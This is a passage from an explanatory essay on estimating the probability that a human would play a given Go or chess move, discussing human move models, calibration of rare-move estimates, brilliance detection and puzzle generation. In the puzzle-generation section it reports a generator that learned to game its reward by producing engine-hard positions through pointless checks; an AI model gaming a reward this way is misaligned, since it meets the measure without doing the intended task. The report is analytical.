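Clock information hardly improves accuracy when players have plenty of time, but it adds about 2.4 points when they have almost none. The hurried moves were also far from random, since both models predicted them more accurately than the unhurried moves. This difference may be partly because players run short of time in different kinds of positions, where the next move can be easier to guess.

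The blunder rates (a blunder is a serious mistake) show how leaving out the clock can distort a human-likelihood figure. The researchers drew moves at random from each model's probabilities, so these rates depend on the whole distribution and not just the top guess. The model without the clock blundered less often than people who were really in time trouble. When the researchers changed only the other model's time inputs, to falsely indicate that the players had a comfortable amount of time, its blunder rate on the same boards fell from 11.4% to 9.0%.

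Tarun Kumar S found that Otter also predicts too few blunders, and argues that this is inherent in training on human games because serious mistakes are rare. The blunder rates in the table count against that explanation, since the model with the clock learned from human games in the usual way and came within 0.2 points of the human rate. A model can rank a sensible move first in nearly every position and still give mistakes the right total probability. The average could still hide errors about particular mistakes, and its closeness to the human rate is weak evidence of calibration for very rare moves.

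The two studies also found different overall gains from adding the clock, 2.38 points for Otter and only 0.73 for the model in the temporal study. Otter's larger gain is surprising because it learned from longer games, where time trouble should matter less. The smaller estimate is safer because the temporal study matched its two models closely and found a similar gain of 0.61 points when it repeated a shorter version of the training three times.

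A larger version of the temporal model beat Maia-3 by 4.92 points in positions where players had less than 5% of their time left. It lost nearly all of this advantage when the researchers replaced its clock information with that of other, randomly chosen positions. Its lead was only 0.42 points on blitz positions filtered the way Monroe and colleagues had filtered theirs. So Maia-3 is still a good predictor of the people it learned from, and its main weakness is in a situation its developers had excluded.

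An engine's thinking time does not determine which clock setting to use. In two seconds, an engine may examine thousands of positions, while a person could do little more than react. The probability that people with ten minutes left would play a move is a different measure from the probability that people in the engine's place with two seconds left would play it.

### The year of the games

How likely people are to play a move also changes over time. KataGo's human network has one group of settings for the opening style of 2016, before AlphaZero, and another for modern openings, each covering 20 kyu to 9 dan. With a third group, the network imitates professionals and strong trainees in any year from 1800 to 2023, using records from that year and the years around it. A user can change the period while keeping the position and rank the same.

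The announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, posted on the Online Go Server forum, gives an example from professional play. In a 3-3 invasion, a player places a stone on the third line from each of two edges to take the corner from an opponent who already has a stone there. In several early opening positions, the network's predictions for this move changed very sharply between 2017 and 2018, just after AlphaGo's successors appeared. The announcement gives no percentages, and the predictions came from a partly trained version of the network. Because they are a model's estimates rather than a count of games, they are evidence that fashion changed but don't measure by how much.

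Such a change can make an old estimate of how likely a human is to play a move out of date. The 1 in 10,000 figure for move 37 was based on human games from before the match, and according to Silver, players later accepted that kind of shoulder hit. Running the position through KataGo's network with the settings for 2015 and 2023 might produce widely different figures, and each could be a good estimate for its year.

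Professionals also study and copy engines' favourite moves, and a model trained on their recent games will give those moves higher probabilities. A high probability for a modern engine's move may therefore reflect the engines' influence on human play. To find out whether the move would have surprised people before they had seen machines play it, one would need a model trained on games from that earlier period.

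### How narrow should the reference class be?

With most models, the user chooses a reference class by entering numbers. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) lets the user describe it in ordinary language. Siu and Istead kept the weights of a strong chess network from the Leela project fixed and trained additional parts that change its move probabilities in response to the description. The description can include the players' ratings and titles, the time allowed and the opening. Another version, UniMaia-Aux, can also use the remaining time and the delay before the last move.

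Users can easily leave something out of a written description. Siu and Istead deliberately trained UniMaia on many incomplete descriptions, so it learned to fill the gaps with plausible play. If a user asks for "a strong player" without mentioning the clock, the network still returns a definite probability, based on the mix of time limits that usually accompanies such a description in the training games.

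A description can also contain too much information. In one of Siu and Istead's tests, the text gives the standard continuation of a named opening, including moves the players have not yet made. This is a fair test of whether the network follows instructions. But a human-likelihood figure produced this way would describe people who already intend to play that opening, and the machine's move might look ordinary only because the description included it.

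Researchers can narrow the class to one person. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work in which models adjusted to an individual's games became better at predicting that person's moves. This class is the most relevant one for a player who wants to know whether they would have found the engine's move, but it would be the wrong one for a spectator who wants to know whether the move would have surprised experts, however accurate the model.

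Narrow classes also have less data. The 117 million games used to train Otter include only 24,227 between a player rated below 1100 and one rated 2000 or above. Tang and colleagues used these uneven games more often in training to compensate, but repeating a game does not add new players or positions. KataGo's documentation warns that its human network may behave badly when the two players are more than nine ranks apart. The software will still produce a probability for a beginner facing a master, but it may be based largely on what the network learned from more evenly matched games.

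## How far can a very small probability be trusted?

A human move model gives a probability even to moves that nobody in its training games made in a similar position. High move-matching accuracy is little reason to trust these small probabilities, because it measures only how often the model's top-ranked move is the one the human played. AlphaGo's policy network would still have scored 57.0% if it had given every rare move ten times the probability, as long as the top-ranked move in each position stayed the same.

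### What the usual scores measure

Hsueh and Ikeda illustrate this weakness with a position in which eight out of ten players choose one move and two choose another. A model that predicts 80% and 20% has the right probabilities, and one that predicts 60% and 40% does not, but both have an accuracy of 80%. The table adds an overconfident model and two scores based on the probability each model gave to the move the human played.

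| Prediction for the two moves | Accuracy | Mean probability of the human's move | Geometric mean of those probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 60% and 40% | 80% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 100% and 0% | 80% | 0.80 | 0 |

The overconfident model, which rules out a move that two people in ten choose, has the highest mean probability. Siu and Istead call this score "expected accuracy". On a test set of rapid chess games, UniMaia-Aux had slightly lower accuracy than the ordinary UniMaia (54.9% against 55.4%) but a higher mean probability (0.443 against 0.418). Siu and Istead take results like this as a sign of better calibration. They may be right, but a model can also raise its mean probability by overstating the probability of common moves.

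The geometric mean comes from the *log-likelihood*, which is the sum of log p_H(a|s) over the moves people played. Dividing this sum by the number of moves and reversing the sign gives the average surprisal. If that average is h bits, the geometric mean is 2^(−h). A model that gives zero probability to a move somebody plays has infinite surprisal, so overconfidence can badly hurt a model's score. In the long run, no model can score better than one that gives the true frequencies.

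*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives moves a probability of 1%, people play them 1% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If every Go position had exactly 250 legal moves, a model that gave each of them 0.4% would be perfectly calibrated, because people play exactly one of the 250 moves in each position. But its log-likelihood would be poor, with an average surprisal of about 8 bits per move.

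Published results for human move models usually include accuracy and sometimes a form of log-likelihood. The last column of the table below converts the different forms of log-likelihood into a geometric mean.

| Model | Accuracy | Geometric mean probability of the human's move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's human network, 16 kyu | 40.0% | 0.098 |
| KataGo's human network, 9 dan | 56.3% | 0.247 |
| Maia 1500 | 51.4% | about 0.19 |
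| Maia 1900 | 51.3% | about 0.21 |
| Maia-2 | 53.3% | about 0.25 |
| Maia-3, small version | 55.4% | about 0.25 |

The KataGo results come from Hsueh and Ikeda. Tang and colleagues tested the original Maia models and Maia-2, using different positions for the two scores. Monroe and colleagues tested Maia-3. The original Maia models for 1500 and 1900 have almost the same accuracy, but the 1900 model typically gives the human's move a higher probability.

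Even the log-likelihood is a poor measure of how accurate a model's probabilities are for the rarest moves. At the better end of the table, the typical human move had a probability of about a quarter, 2,500 times the figure for move 37. Suppose a Go position has 150 legal moves that are each played once in 10,000 times, and a model gives each of them half the correct probability. If every position were like this, the error would lower a geometric mean of 0.247 only to 0.246. Giving each move a tenth of the correct probability would lower it to 0.242.

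### Testing rare moves together

Researchers have to pool many moves to check probabilities near 1 in 10,000. A million Go positions with about 250 legal moves each give about 250 million position-move pairs. Suppose the model gives 25 million of these pairs a probability near 1 in 10,000. If those probabilities are well calibrated, people should have played about 2,500 of the moves. The standard deviation is about 50, so the count would usually fall between 2,400 and 2,600. The true range would be somewhat wider because positions from the same game resemble one another. A count of 5,000 would mean people play such moves twice as often as the model predicts.

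DeepMind had enough data for this test in its million held-out KGS positions, but the main result it published from them is the accuracy.

Passing the test would show only that the 25 million estimates were right on average. Suppose people would never play half of those moves and would play each of the others once in 5,000 times. The count would still be about 2,500, but every estimate would be wrong. Researchers could narrow the test to moves that resemble the one in question, such as shoulder hits on the fifth line, but they would soon have too little data. With 20,000 such moves, the expected count is two, which would also be an unremarkable result if the true frequency were 1 in 5,000.

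Testing the estimate for a single position would require showing that position to a very large number of people. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000, there would be a 37% chance that none of 10,000 players chose the move. About 30,000 players would all have to avoid the move before a researcher could conclude, with 95% confidence, that the probability was below 1 in 10,000, and there are not that many professional Go players.

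Data on the strongest chess players are also scarce. In the main test set that Monroe and colleagues used, only 205 positions come from players rated above 2850. Even accuracy on those positions would have a margin of error of more than 7 percentage points. If each position had 20 moves with a probability near 1 in 10,000, the expected number of such moves played across all 205 positions would be 0.4.

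No published work seems to compare stated and observed frequencies at this level for a human move model. The closest results group moves by some other property, as in the comparison of human and predicted blunder rates under time pressure. Hsueh and Ikeda grouped moves by their distance from the previous move, defined as the sum of the horizontal gap, the vertical gap and the larger of the two. In games between 16 kyu players, the average distance was 6.56, compared with 11.58 for moves drawn from the probabilities of KataGo's human network in the same positions. At 9 dan, the averages were 8.77 for people and 10.44 for the network.

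KataGo's network therefore gave too much probability to distant moves and too little to nearby replies. In one game between 1 kyu players, White answered a black stone by playing right next to it. The network gave this reply a probability of 7.7%, and the correction for distance raised it to 41.3%. For 9 dan players, the correction gave the nearest moves four times as much weight as the most distant ones, and for 16 kyu players it gave them 26 times as much. If an engine's surprising move is far from the previous one, the uncorrected human-likelihood figure is probably too high.

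The cause of this error is not entirely clear. Hsueh and Ikeda say the network does not take the preceding positions as input, which would explain why it underrates direct replies. But if the network does use the order of moves, as KataGo's documentation suggests, the error might be smaller when a user supplies the full game record.

### People often play some rare move

In the invented Go position, 150 legal moves each have a probability of 0.0001. Their total probability is 0.015, so a human plays one of them about once in 67 such positions, far more often than any particular one. A player who faced 100 positions like this in a game would have a 78% chance of playing at least one "1 in 10,000 move". Many of these moves would be slips or personal habits, and a few might be excellent.

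A probability of 1 in 10,000 does not mean that no human could find the move. Among a million people facing the same position, about 100 would be expected to play it. Hassabis gave the same figure for move 78, which was played by a human, Lee.

Commentators singled out move 37 because it looked strange, and the probability came afterwards. In a long match, almost any player will make some moves that a human move model rates as very unlikely. A fairer test of whether AlphaGo played unusually would set a probability threshold before looking at the results, then count how many of AlphaGo's moves and how many of Lee's fell below it across the five games.

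### Sources of error

The softmax temperature is one source of error, as with AlphaGo's search prior. Experiments by Hsueh and Ikeda suggest that even the raw probabilities of KataGo's human network may need adjusting. Hsueh and Ikeda set the network to the approximate ranks of three other Go programs and had it play 200 games against each. When it drew its moves at random from the raw probabilities, it won between 24.5% and 38.5% of the games. It should have won about half if the probabilities had matched human play at those ranks. The approximate ranks may explain part of the shortfall, but the network may also give bad moves too much probability.

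After correcting for distance, Hsueh and Ikeda raised the probabilities to a power between 1.05 and 1.2 and rescaled them to add up to 1. This brought the win rates close to 50%. Before rescaling, a power of 1.2 reduces 50% to about 44%, but 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 63,000. They chose the power to match playing strength, so their results do not show that the smaller probability is closer to how often people play the move.

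Another source of error is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model learned from and those it is used in. Machines create positions that people rarely reach, and a pooled test on human games cannot show how well the model is calibrated there. Siu and Istead found such a shift when they had UniMaia imitate players rated far below anyone in its training data. Its predictions partly drifted back towards stronger play, probably because the model is built around a strong chess network.

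The model may also have learned from different people than the ones the question is about. AlphaGo's published policy network learned from strong amateurs playing online, whereas spectators of the match wanted to know whether a professional would have played move 37. Some evidence suggests that predictions of common moves carry over from one group to another. Siu and Istead trained UniMaia only on Lichess games, but it matched 61.6% of the moves in a test set drawn from tournament games played in person, compared with 55.9% in a comparable Lichess test set. The tournament moves may have been easier to predict, and neither result tests predictions of the rarest moves.

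Hsueh and Ikeda found that a model of human play can fail to predict some professional moves. KataGo's human network, using its professional setting for 2022, matched 56.6% of the moves in professional games from that year. Combining it with KataGo's self-play network raised this to 58.6%, so the self-play network must have contained information about professional moves that the human network lacked. A human-likelihood figure may therefore be too low for a move that strong engines rate highly and professionals can sometimes find.

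Different human move models can also give very different probabilities to the same move. Tang and colleagues plotted the probabilities that Maia-2 and the original Maia for 1900 players gave to moves people had played. Many of the points lay towards the corner where Maia-2's probability was near 1 and the older model's was near 0, especially when the human move was a mistake. This is an improvement for those moves, as Tang and colleagues say, but it also means that a report based on the older model could have called a move almost impossible for a human when Maia-2 would have predicted it.

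Probability estimates for expert moves are likely to change further. Monroe and colleagues distinguish the randomness in people's choices, which no model can remove, from uncertainty that a better model could reduce. They argue that weak players' moves are more random, while strong players' moves are more consistent but harder to model. In their experiments, making the model larger improved predictions of strong play several times more than predictions of weak play.

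### Later estimates of move 37

No one seems to have published an estimate for move 37 from a later human move model. In *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, KataGo's main developer writes that a recent KataGo network, trained on self-play, gives the move about 25% before any search. That is a surprisal of 2 bits, compared with 13.3 bits for 1 in 10,000. The 25% is a search prior, so it does not show that the 1 in 10,000 estimate of human likelihood was wrong.

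An older analysis is even further from being a re-estimate. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), from a website for reviewing Go games, reports that KataGo would have inserted another exchange of moves and then played move 37. This is evidence of KataGo's preference, but it gives no probability that a human would play the move.

KataGo's human network is free to download, so anyone could use it to calculate a new figure. A setting for a year well before 2016 would be safest, because a 2015 setting might also reflect games played after the match.

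### What to report with the figure

A careful report should make clear what the probability describes and how well it has been tested. The table compares what DeepMind has published about move 37 with this standard.

| Item | What a report should state | What is public for move 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the network, its training games, and whether the output is raw or adjusted | no specific network or adjustment |
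| Population | the players' level, and whether they are online amateurs or professionals | "a human" |
| Conditions | the year, the time available, and whether earlier moves count | none |
| Uncertainty | a calibration test on similarly rare moves, and the range across several models | none |

With invented numbers, such a report could read: "A network trained on online games played before 2016 between players ranked 6 to 9 dan gave this move a raw probability of 0.01%, taking into account the earlier moves but not the clock. In other games, similar players played 0.013% of the moves that the network rated near 0.01%. Two other models of human moves gave it 0.004% and 0.05%. None of the three models has been tested on positions from games against machines."

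If a model's calibration has been checked only for probabilities down to 1 in 1,000, its developers should say "probably less than 1 in 1,000", even if the network outputs 0.0001 (1 in 10,000).

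## What does the probability add beside the engine's own evaluation?

Because neither the engine's evaluation nor the human-likelihood figure determines the other, a move can fall into any of four groups:

| | Good according to the engine | Bad according to the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Likely for a human | ordinary good move | natural mistake |
| Unlikely for a human | move people miss | odd mistake |

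Sorting moves this way requires one cut-off for the evaluation and another for the probability. A convenient measure for the evaluation is the loss, L(a), which is the chance of winning after the best move minus the chance after move a. Suppose a move is good if its loss is less than 5 percentage points, and likely if at least 10% of people would play it. In the invented position with three legal moves, A is then an ordinary good move (96% likely, 4-point loss), B is a good move that people miss (2% likely, no loss) and C is an odd mistake (2% likely, 47-point loss). If the cut-off for a good move were 3 points, A would count as a natural mistake.

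### Examples from chess

A well-known beginners' trap provides examples of three groups. After 1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5, White's queen and bishop both attack a pawn beside Black's king, and White threatens checkmate by taking it with the queen.

- Black can push a pawn to g6, which blocks the queen's path and attacks the queen. This is an ordinary good move.
- Black can bring a knight to f6. This also attacks the queen, but it leaves the threat in place and White wins at once. It is a natural mistake, because bringing out a piece and attacking the queen is often a good idea.
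- Black can move the queen to g5, where White's queen takes it for nothing. This is an odd mistake, since it is hard to see what a person would hope to gain.

These labels come from general chess experience, but a model's predictions can also identify a natural mistake. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe a player's pawn move to b6 as "tempting but wrong". The nine Maia models predict that people stop playing this move at a rating of about 1500. It is therefore a natural mistake for a player rated 1200 and an odd one for a player rated 1800, although the engine's evaluation is the same for both.

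This difference could be useful in teaching. An evaluation alone would give two blunders the same score if they worsened the position equally. When people make a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a program could use such predictions to separate a player's predictable mistakes from more random ones, because a player who keeps making a predictable kind of mistake knows what to practise.

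A clear example of a good move that people miss comes from a puzzle generated by a DeepMind system. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) reports what three experts thought of the system's puzzles. In this puzzle, White's king is exposed and White's queen is out of play near the edge of the board. The only winning move is a rook check on g6, which leaves both of White's rooks where Black can take them. After Black takes one, White moves the queen to the corner square a1. Black takes the other rook, and the queen comes to f6 with an attack that Black cannot stop.

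One of the experts, Amatzia Avni, said that a player would certainly not think of the rook check first. His opinion is good evidence that people would often miss the move, but it does not give a probability.

### Why a low probability is not enough

Like moves B and C in the invented position, the winning rook check on g6 and the losing queen move to g5 could have the same probability of being played by a human. A listener should interpret a low probability differently depending on who played the move.

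Suppose a position has 20 moves that people each play once in 1,000 times, and only one of the 20 is excellent. When a person plays one of these moves, it is the excellent one 5% of the time. Suppose that for a strong engine the figure is 98%. The surprisal is about 10 bits either way, but the move is probably a blunder if a person played it and excellent if the engine did. The difference comes entirely from what the listener already knows about the engine's strength. Hassabis's readers knew that AlphaGo had won the game in which it played move 37, so they had reason to take "1 in 10,000" as a sign of originality.

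Adding the engine's evaluation helps, but it is not an independent check. An engine usually plays a move because its search rated the move highly. If the search was wrong, the evaluation will be wrong too, and a blunder will look like a discovery. A different engine, or the same one with much more time, would provide a better check.

### A simple test for brilliant moves

Chess players call a move "brilliant" if it is both strong and hard to find, and annotators mark it with two exclamation points. *In Search of Brilliancies in Chess*, a Lichess post by HollowLeaf, discusses finding such moves automatically by flagging Stockfish's best move if Maia gives it a low probability and the second-best move is much worse. It also mentions an earlier detector that flagged Stockfish's best move when Leela Chess Zero's policy, without search, gave it a probability below 2.5%.

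Only the version with Maia uses a human-likelihood figure, because Leela learned from self-play. In the invented position, B would pass a test requiring a probability below 2.5% if the test used its human probability of 2%, but fail if it used the machine's own prior of 15%. The condition about the second-best move would exclude B either way, since A is only four points worse. That condition is sensible because a rare move is less impressive when the usual move is nearly as good.

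### Predicting which moves people call brilliant

Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, tested how well a program can predict this label. They extracted 8,574 games from the 624 most popular "studies" on Lichess, which are collections of games with users' comments. Users had marked 820 moves as brilliant and 1,637 as good (a single exclamation point). Another 4,518 moves had some other non-negative annotation, and the researchers used 1,600 of these.

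For each move, they ran two engines from the position before it: Leela with its largest self-play network, and the Maia model for players rated about 1900, which they combined with tree search. Each engine searched 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 positions, which made ten search trees per move. They calculated 398 features from each tree, or 3,980 per move, including whether the search had reached the move, whether it rated the move best, the estimated chance of winning, and the tree's height and width. They measured the tree's shape because they thought a position with many ways to win offers little chance for brilliance, while one with a single long path to victory may offer more.

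Several programs then learned to separate brilliant moves from the rest. The simplest used logistic regression, which adds up the features with learned weights and converts the total into a probability. The best was a neural network that processed each tree separately before combining them.

| Information and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leela's and Maia's chances of winning after the largest search, logistic regression | 61% |
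| The same chances after all five sizes of search, logistic regression | 68% |
| All features, logistic regression | 74% |
| All features, best neural network | 79% |

These accuracies give equal weight to brilliant and other moves, so guessing would score 50%. The rise from 61% to 68% shows that knowing how an engine's evaluation changes during its search helps identify brilliant moves. Brilliant moves tended to look weak after a search of 10 positions and strong after a longer one. With Maia's network, they looked very weak at first, and its estimates for them stayed below Leela's.

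On moves kept out of training, the best network recognised 71% of the brilliant moves and correctly rejected 85% of the others. Zaidi and Guerzhoy report that 83% of the moves it called brilliant really were, but this figure holds only if half of all moves are brilliant. If one move in 1,000 were brilliant, a network with the same error rates would wrongly flag about 150 moves in every 1,000 and correctly flag 0.7 on average, so fewer than 1% of the flagged moves would be brilliant. False alarms might be rarer in practice, because the other moves in the test had also caught an annotator's attention, and ordinary moves may be easier to reject.

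To find out what Maia contributed, the researchers changed its estimated result after each move to −1, a certain loss, and left everything else the same. The network's brilliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.026 across 4,057 moves. This suggests, as one would expect, that moves a weaker engine underrates are more likely to count as brilliant. But the effect is small and uneven, with a standard deviation of 0.047. It is also a little unclear what the rise means, because the researchers had also used −1 when a search had not reached a move. Some of the rise may reflect moves that Maia's search never reached, rather than moves it rated badly.

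The experiment changed Maia's evaluation, not the probability that a human would play the move. The features include search probabilities, which should be close to human-likelihood figures when Maia's network is used, but the published comparisons do not isolate their effect. Zaidi and Guerzhoy's results support the general idea that brilliance combines strength with difficulty, but do not show how much a human-likelihood figure would add to a strong engine's evaluation.

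Anonymous Lichess users supplied the labels, and Zaidi and Guerzhoy warn that experts might disagree. An annotator may also be praising a famous game or a move that an engine has already approved.

### Generating surprising puzzles without a model of people

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, the DeepMind work that produced the rook sacrifice, measures surprise without a human move model. A program had to create positions with a single winning move that is counter-intuitive, and the paper uses two tests for this.

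A solution counts as unique if the best move scores at least 0.5 higher than the second-best on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. If the second-best move leaves the game level, the best move must give an advantage of about three pawns.

The counter-intuitiveness test relies on how far ahead Stockfish must search before it first finds the right move. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, state the formula compactly:

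r = 0.8 · d/50 − 0.1 · v/9.

Here d is the search depth at which Stockfish first picks the move, up to 50, and v is the value of any piece the move captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. A position passes if r is above 0.1, which requires a depth of at least 7 if the move captures nothing and at least 13 if it captures a queen. The penalty for captures makes sense because people readily consider capturing a queen.

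The DeepMind researchers chose the formula by testing features on a small set of positions they had labelled by hand as counter-intuitive or not. They scored each formula on how well it ranked the counter-intuitive positions above the others, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score a little over 0.5. On 41 positions kept out of the tuning, the winning formula scored 0.74. Search depth alone scored the same, so the penalty for captures added almost nothing on those positions. They also tried the gap between AlphaZero's prior and its final visits, but it has no weight in the final formula. Because they also used the 41 positions to choose between formulas, 0.74 is probably slightly too high.

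The size of the evaluation gap was a poor guide to surprise. A ranking by whether the solution was unique scored only 0.38. A move can be the only good one and still be obvious. About 95% of Lichess puzzles have a unique solution by the researchers' test, but only about 2% also pass the test for counter-intuitiveness. Selkee and colleagues then trained their own generator to produce unique solutions on a requested theme. The share of positions with both a unique solution and the requested theme rose from 22.4% to 42.3%, but among positions with a unique solution, the share that were counter-intuitive fell from 0.93% to 0.36%.

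Search depth is somewhat related to how difficult people find a puzzle. Lichess gives each puzzle a rating that rises when people fail to solve it. Across about 36,000 puzzles, the correlation between this rating and the counter-intuitiveness score was 0.34, so the score accounts for about 12% of the variation in the ratings. The score had almost no correlation with the puzzles' popularity.

The main weakness appeared when the researchers trained a generator with a reward for passing the tests. It learned to produce positions that were hard for engines but not interesting to people, for example by letting the defender give a series of pointless checks. Such checks can delay Stockfish in finding that a move wins, which raises d, although a person may find the move as easily as before. A human move model would be less likely to reward these positions, since the move's human probability could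 stay high. The DeepMind researchers mention Maia as a possible improvement, but a generator rewarded for moves to which Maia gives low probabilities might learn to produce strange positions in which Maia predicts human moves badly.

### What chess experts thought of the puzzles

With filters to keep the positions varied and realistic, the trained generator's puzzles passed both tests 2.5% of the time, up from 0.22% before this training. Eight strong players, rated between 2000 and 2400 on Lichess, then scored 40 puzzles from 0 (poor) to 3 (perfect), with ten puzzles from each of four sources.

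| Source of puzzles | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Generator, automatic selection | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Generated puzzles chosen by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

Even when a program selected them, the generated puzzles were rated higher than those from Lichess, but they were rated higher than the book puzzles only after experienced players had picked the best ones. The chosen puzzles and the book puzzles differed by 0.07 in counter-intuitiveness, well below the standard deviations of 0.2. The study also provides little evidence on whether the formula matches human surprise, because all 40 puzzles had already passed the counter-intuitiveness test and the players never compared high-scoring positions with low-scoring ones.

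The three experts in Veeriah and colleagues' review were positive overall but rarely chose the same favourites, and the rook sacrifice was the only puzzle all three admired. They found some of the others trivial or unrealistic, and thought the collection lacked the depth of the best traditional compositions. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler loses interest in a puzzle when one side's pieces are clearly misplaced. A position can therefore contain a strong and surprising move without being beautiful, and even experts who agree about a move's strength may disagree about its appeal.

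### The Maia project's analysis site

Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia Platform v1* (2025) describes a page on the project's website where players can see Maia-2's predictions of human moves alongside Stockfish's evaluations. A graph called Moves by Rating shows how likely players at each level are to choose each candidate move. The Move Map combines each move's popularity and quality in one plot, and the list of moves labels blunders and "surprisingly good moves".

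The site has since added Maia-3, according to Maia Chess's *Maia-3*, and Maia Chess lists available ratings from 600 to 2600 on the Lichess scale. Users can load any game or position, so someone puzzled by an engine's move can find it among the candidates and see its probability for several levels of player. If the probability rises from 1% at a rating of 1000 to 40% at 2200, the move is probably something a student can learn. If it stays at 1% throughout, the move may surprise even strong players.

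A further display, the Blunder Meter, shows how players of a chosen rating divide between good, acceptable and bad moves. A natural way to calculate the chance of a blunder is to add up the human probabilities of all the bad moves. The same two sets of numbers also give the average loss:

average loss = Σ p_H(a|s) · L(a).

In the invented position, the average loss is 0.96 × 4 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.02 × 47, or about 4.8 points. People would almost always play A, so the position is not dangerous, and the engine's improvement over ordinary play is modest. Suppose instead that people played A 50% of the time, C 48%, and B, the engine's move, still 2%. The average loss would then be about 24.6 points, and the engine's move would avoid a mistake that nearly half of players make. The probabilities of the other moves can therefore explain more about why the engine's move matters than its rarity can.

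### The predictor in the World Championship broadcast

FIDE, the international chess federation, showed human move probabilities to a much larger audience during its broadcast of the 2026 World Championship. Vidit Gujrathi, an Indian grandmaster, started building the predictor, Kibitz, in June 2026. According to The New Indian Express, the broadcast showed messages of the form "Gukesh's next move likely will be X" with a percentage, and did the same for his opponent, Sindarov.

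Broadcasts usually show Stockfish's preferred continuation, but even players rated over 2700 often choose something else, which may baffle casual viewers. Gujrathi wanted to solve this problem, and the predictor does so by showing viewers which move a person is likely to play, whether or not it is best.

The predictor forecasts a human player's next move, so its percentages don't explain an engine's choice. To use them for that, the broadcaster would need to look up the probability of Stockfish's top move, even when that move was far down the predictor's list. The screen could then show, for example, that Gukesh has a 3% chance of playing Stockfish's top move. FIDE would also have to decide whether the percentage should describe Gukesh himself or grandmasters in general.

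Viewers would need some evidence that the predictions are accurate, too. The New Indian Express reports neither the method nor how often the predictions are right. The small probabilities given to an engine's surprising moves would also have to be reliable.

The broadcast also showed statistics from past games. After the opening of the first game, it reported that 381 earlier games had reached the same position, with White winning 37%, Black winning 15% and the rest drawn. For a position this common, a broadcaster could count how often people had played the engine's move. But 381 games are too few to measure how often people play very rare moves. If a move appeared in none of them, a broadcaster could conclude with 95% confidence only that people play it less than about 0.8% of the time.

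### Explaining how a better strategy differs from a human one

A percentage can warn players that they would probably have missed a move, but it doesn't tell them what to look for next time. In *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability*, Kantack, Cohen and colleagues (2021) tried to give this kind of advice by comparing a human strategy with a better one. They studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited supply of clues to help one another play cards safely.

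Their program judges each action by twelve factors that Hanabi players had suggested, such as whether it is likely to play a useful card. It multiplies the expected effect on each factor by a weight and chooses the action with the highest total. The weights therefore define its strategy. The researchers adjusted the weights in one version to win when playing with copies of itself, and in another to match 376 decisions by one of the researchers. The second version agreed with 64.2% of those decisions. Because the same decisions had guided the adjustment, this figure measures fit to one player.

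Two of the weights show how the comparison works:

| Factor | Human-like strategy | Self-play strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding a card that is not the last needed copy | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Giving any clue, for each clue the team has available | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the team has one clue available, and a player must choose between discarding such a card and giving a clue that has no other benefit. Under the human-like strategy, the clue is worth 0.5 and the discard 0.1, so the player gives the clue. Under the self-play strategy, the clue is worth nothing and the discard 0.8, so the player discards. The advice to the human would be to value safe discards more and spare clues less.

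Kantack and colleagues express the advice as changes because people turned out to describe their own strategies poorly. The program's original weights were meant to reflect how people play, but the researchers had to alter them considerably before the weights predicted a person's decisions. A player who misjudges how much they value a discard would gain little from hearing that its proper weight is 0.8, but could use advice to value it more even without knowing their current weight.

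To generate the advice, the program looks for a small change to the better strategy that would make it choose the human's actions. It then reverses that change and drops the adjustments that matter least, so the person has less to remember. Different changes can explain the same decisions equally well, so the advice is one possible description of how the strategies differ and may not identify what the person was thinking.

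The researchers tested the method on a software agent. They started with the self-play strategy, raised its weight for safe discards from 0.8 to 10, and repeatedly applied the program's advice on how to match the human decisions. After 40 rounds, the agent agreed with 68% of the human decisions, compared with 64% after the earlier adjustment, and the process took minutes instead of hours. One caption names the self-play agent as the target instead of the human, which makes the result harder to interpret.

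No person in this test played Hanabi after receiving advice. The agent followed every instruction exactly, which people would not do, and according to the main description it was learning to imitate a person, not to play better. The study therefore shows that a program can turn the difference between two strategies into short instructions, but not that the instructions help people understand or improve. The paper also reports scores from games its agents played with people, including a comparison with a pool of 21 human teammates, but these scores measure teamwork, not the value of an explanation.

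To test whether the probability alone is useful, researchers would need to measure what people can do after seeing it. They could show chess players a series of engine moves and randomly assign each player to see only the engine's evaluations, the evaluations with the probability that a human would play each move, or the evaluations with those probabilities shuffled between positions. The shuffled probabilities would control for the possibility that any precise-looking number makes an explanation more convincing. All the players would then try to find the best move in new positions and predict what the engine would play. If the real probabilities helped, the players who saw them should do better than both other groups, not just report that the engine's moves made more sense.

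## Does the probability explain why the machine chose the move?

Suppose an engine plays B, the invented move that people choose 2% of the time, and a spectator asks why. Whether "a human would have played this with probability 2%" answers the question depends on what an explanation has to do. Philosophers of science have proposed several accounts of explanation for cases such as infections and nerve cells, and these can also be applied to a machine's choice of move.

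### Hempel: showing that the event was to be expected

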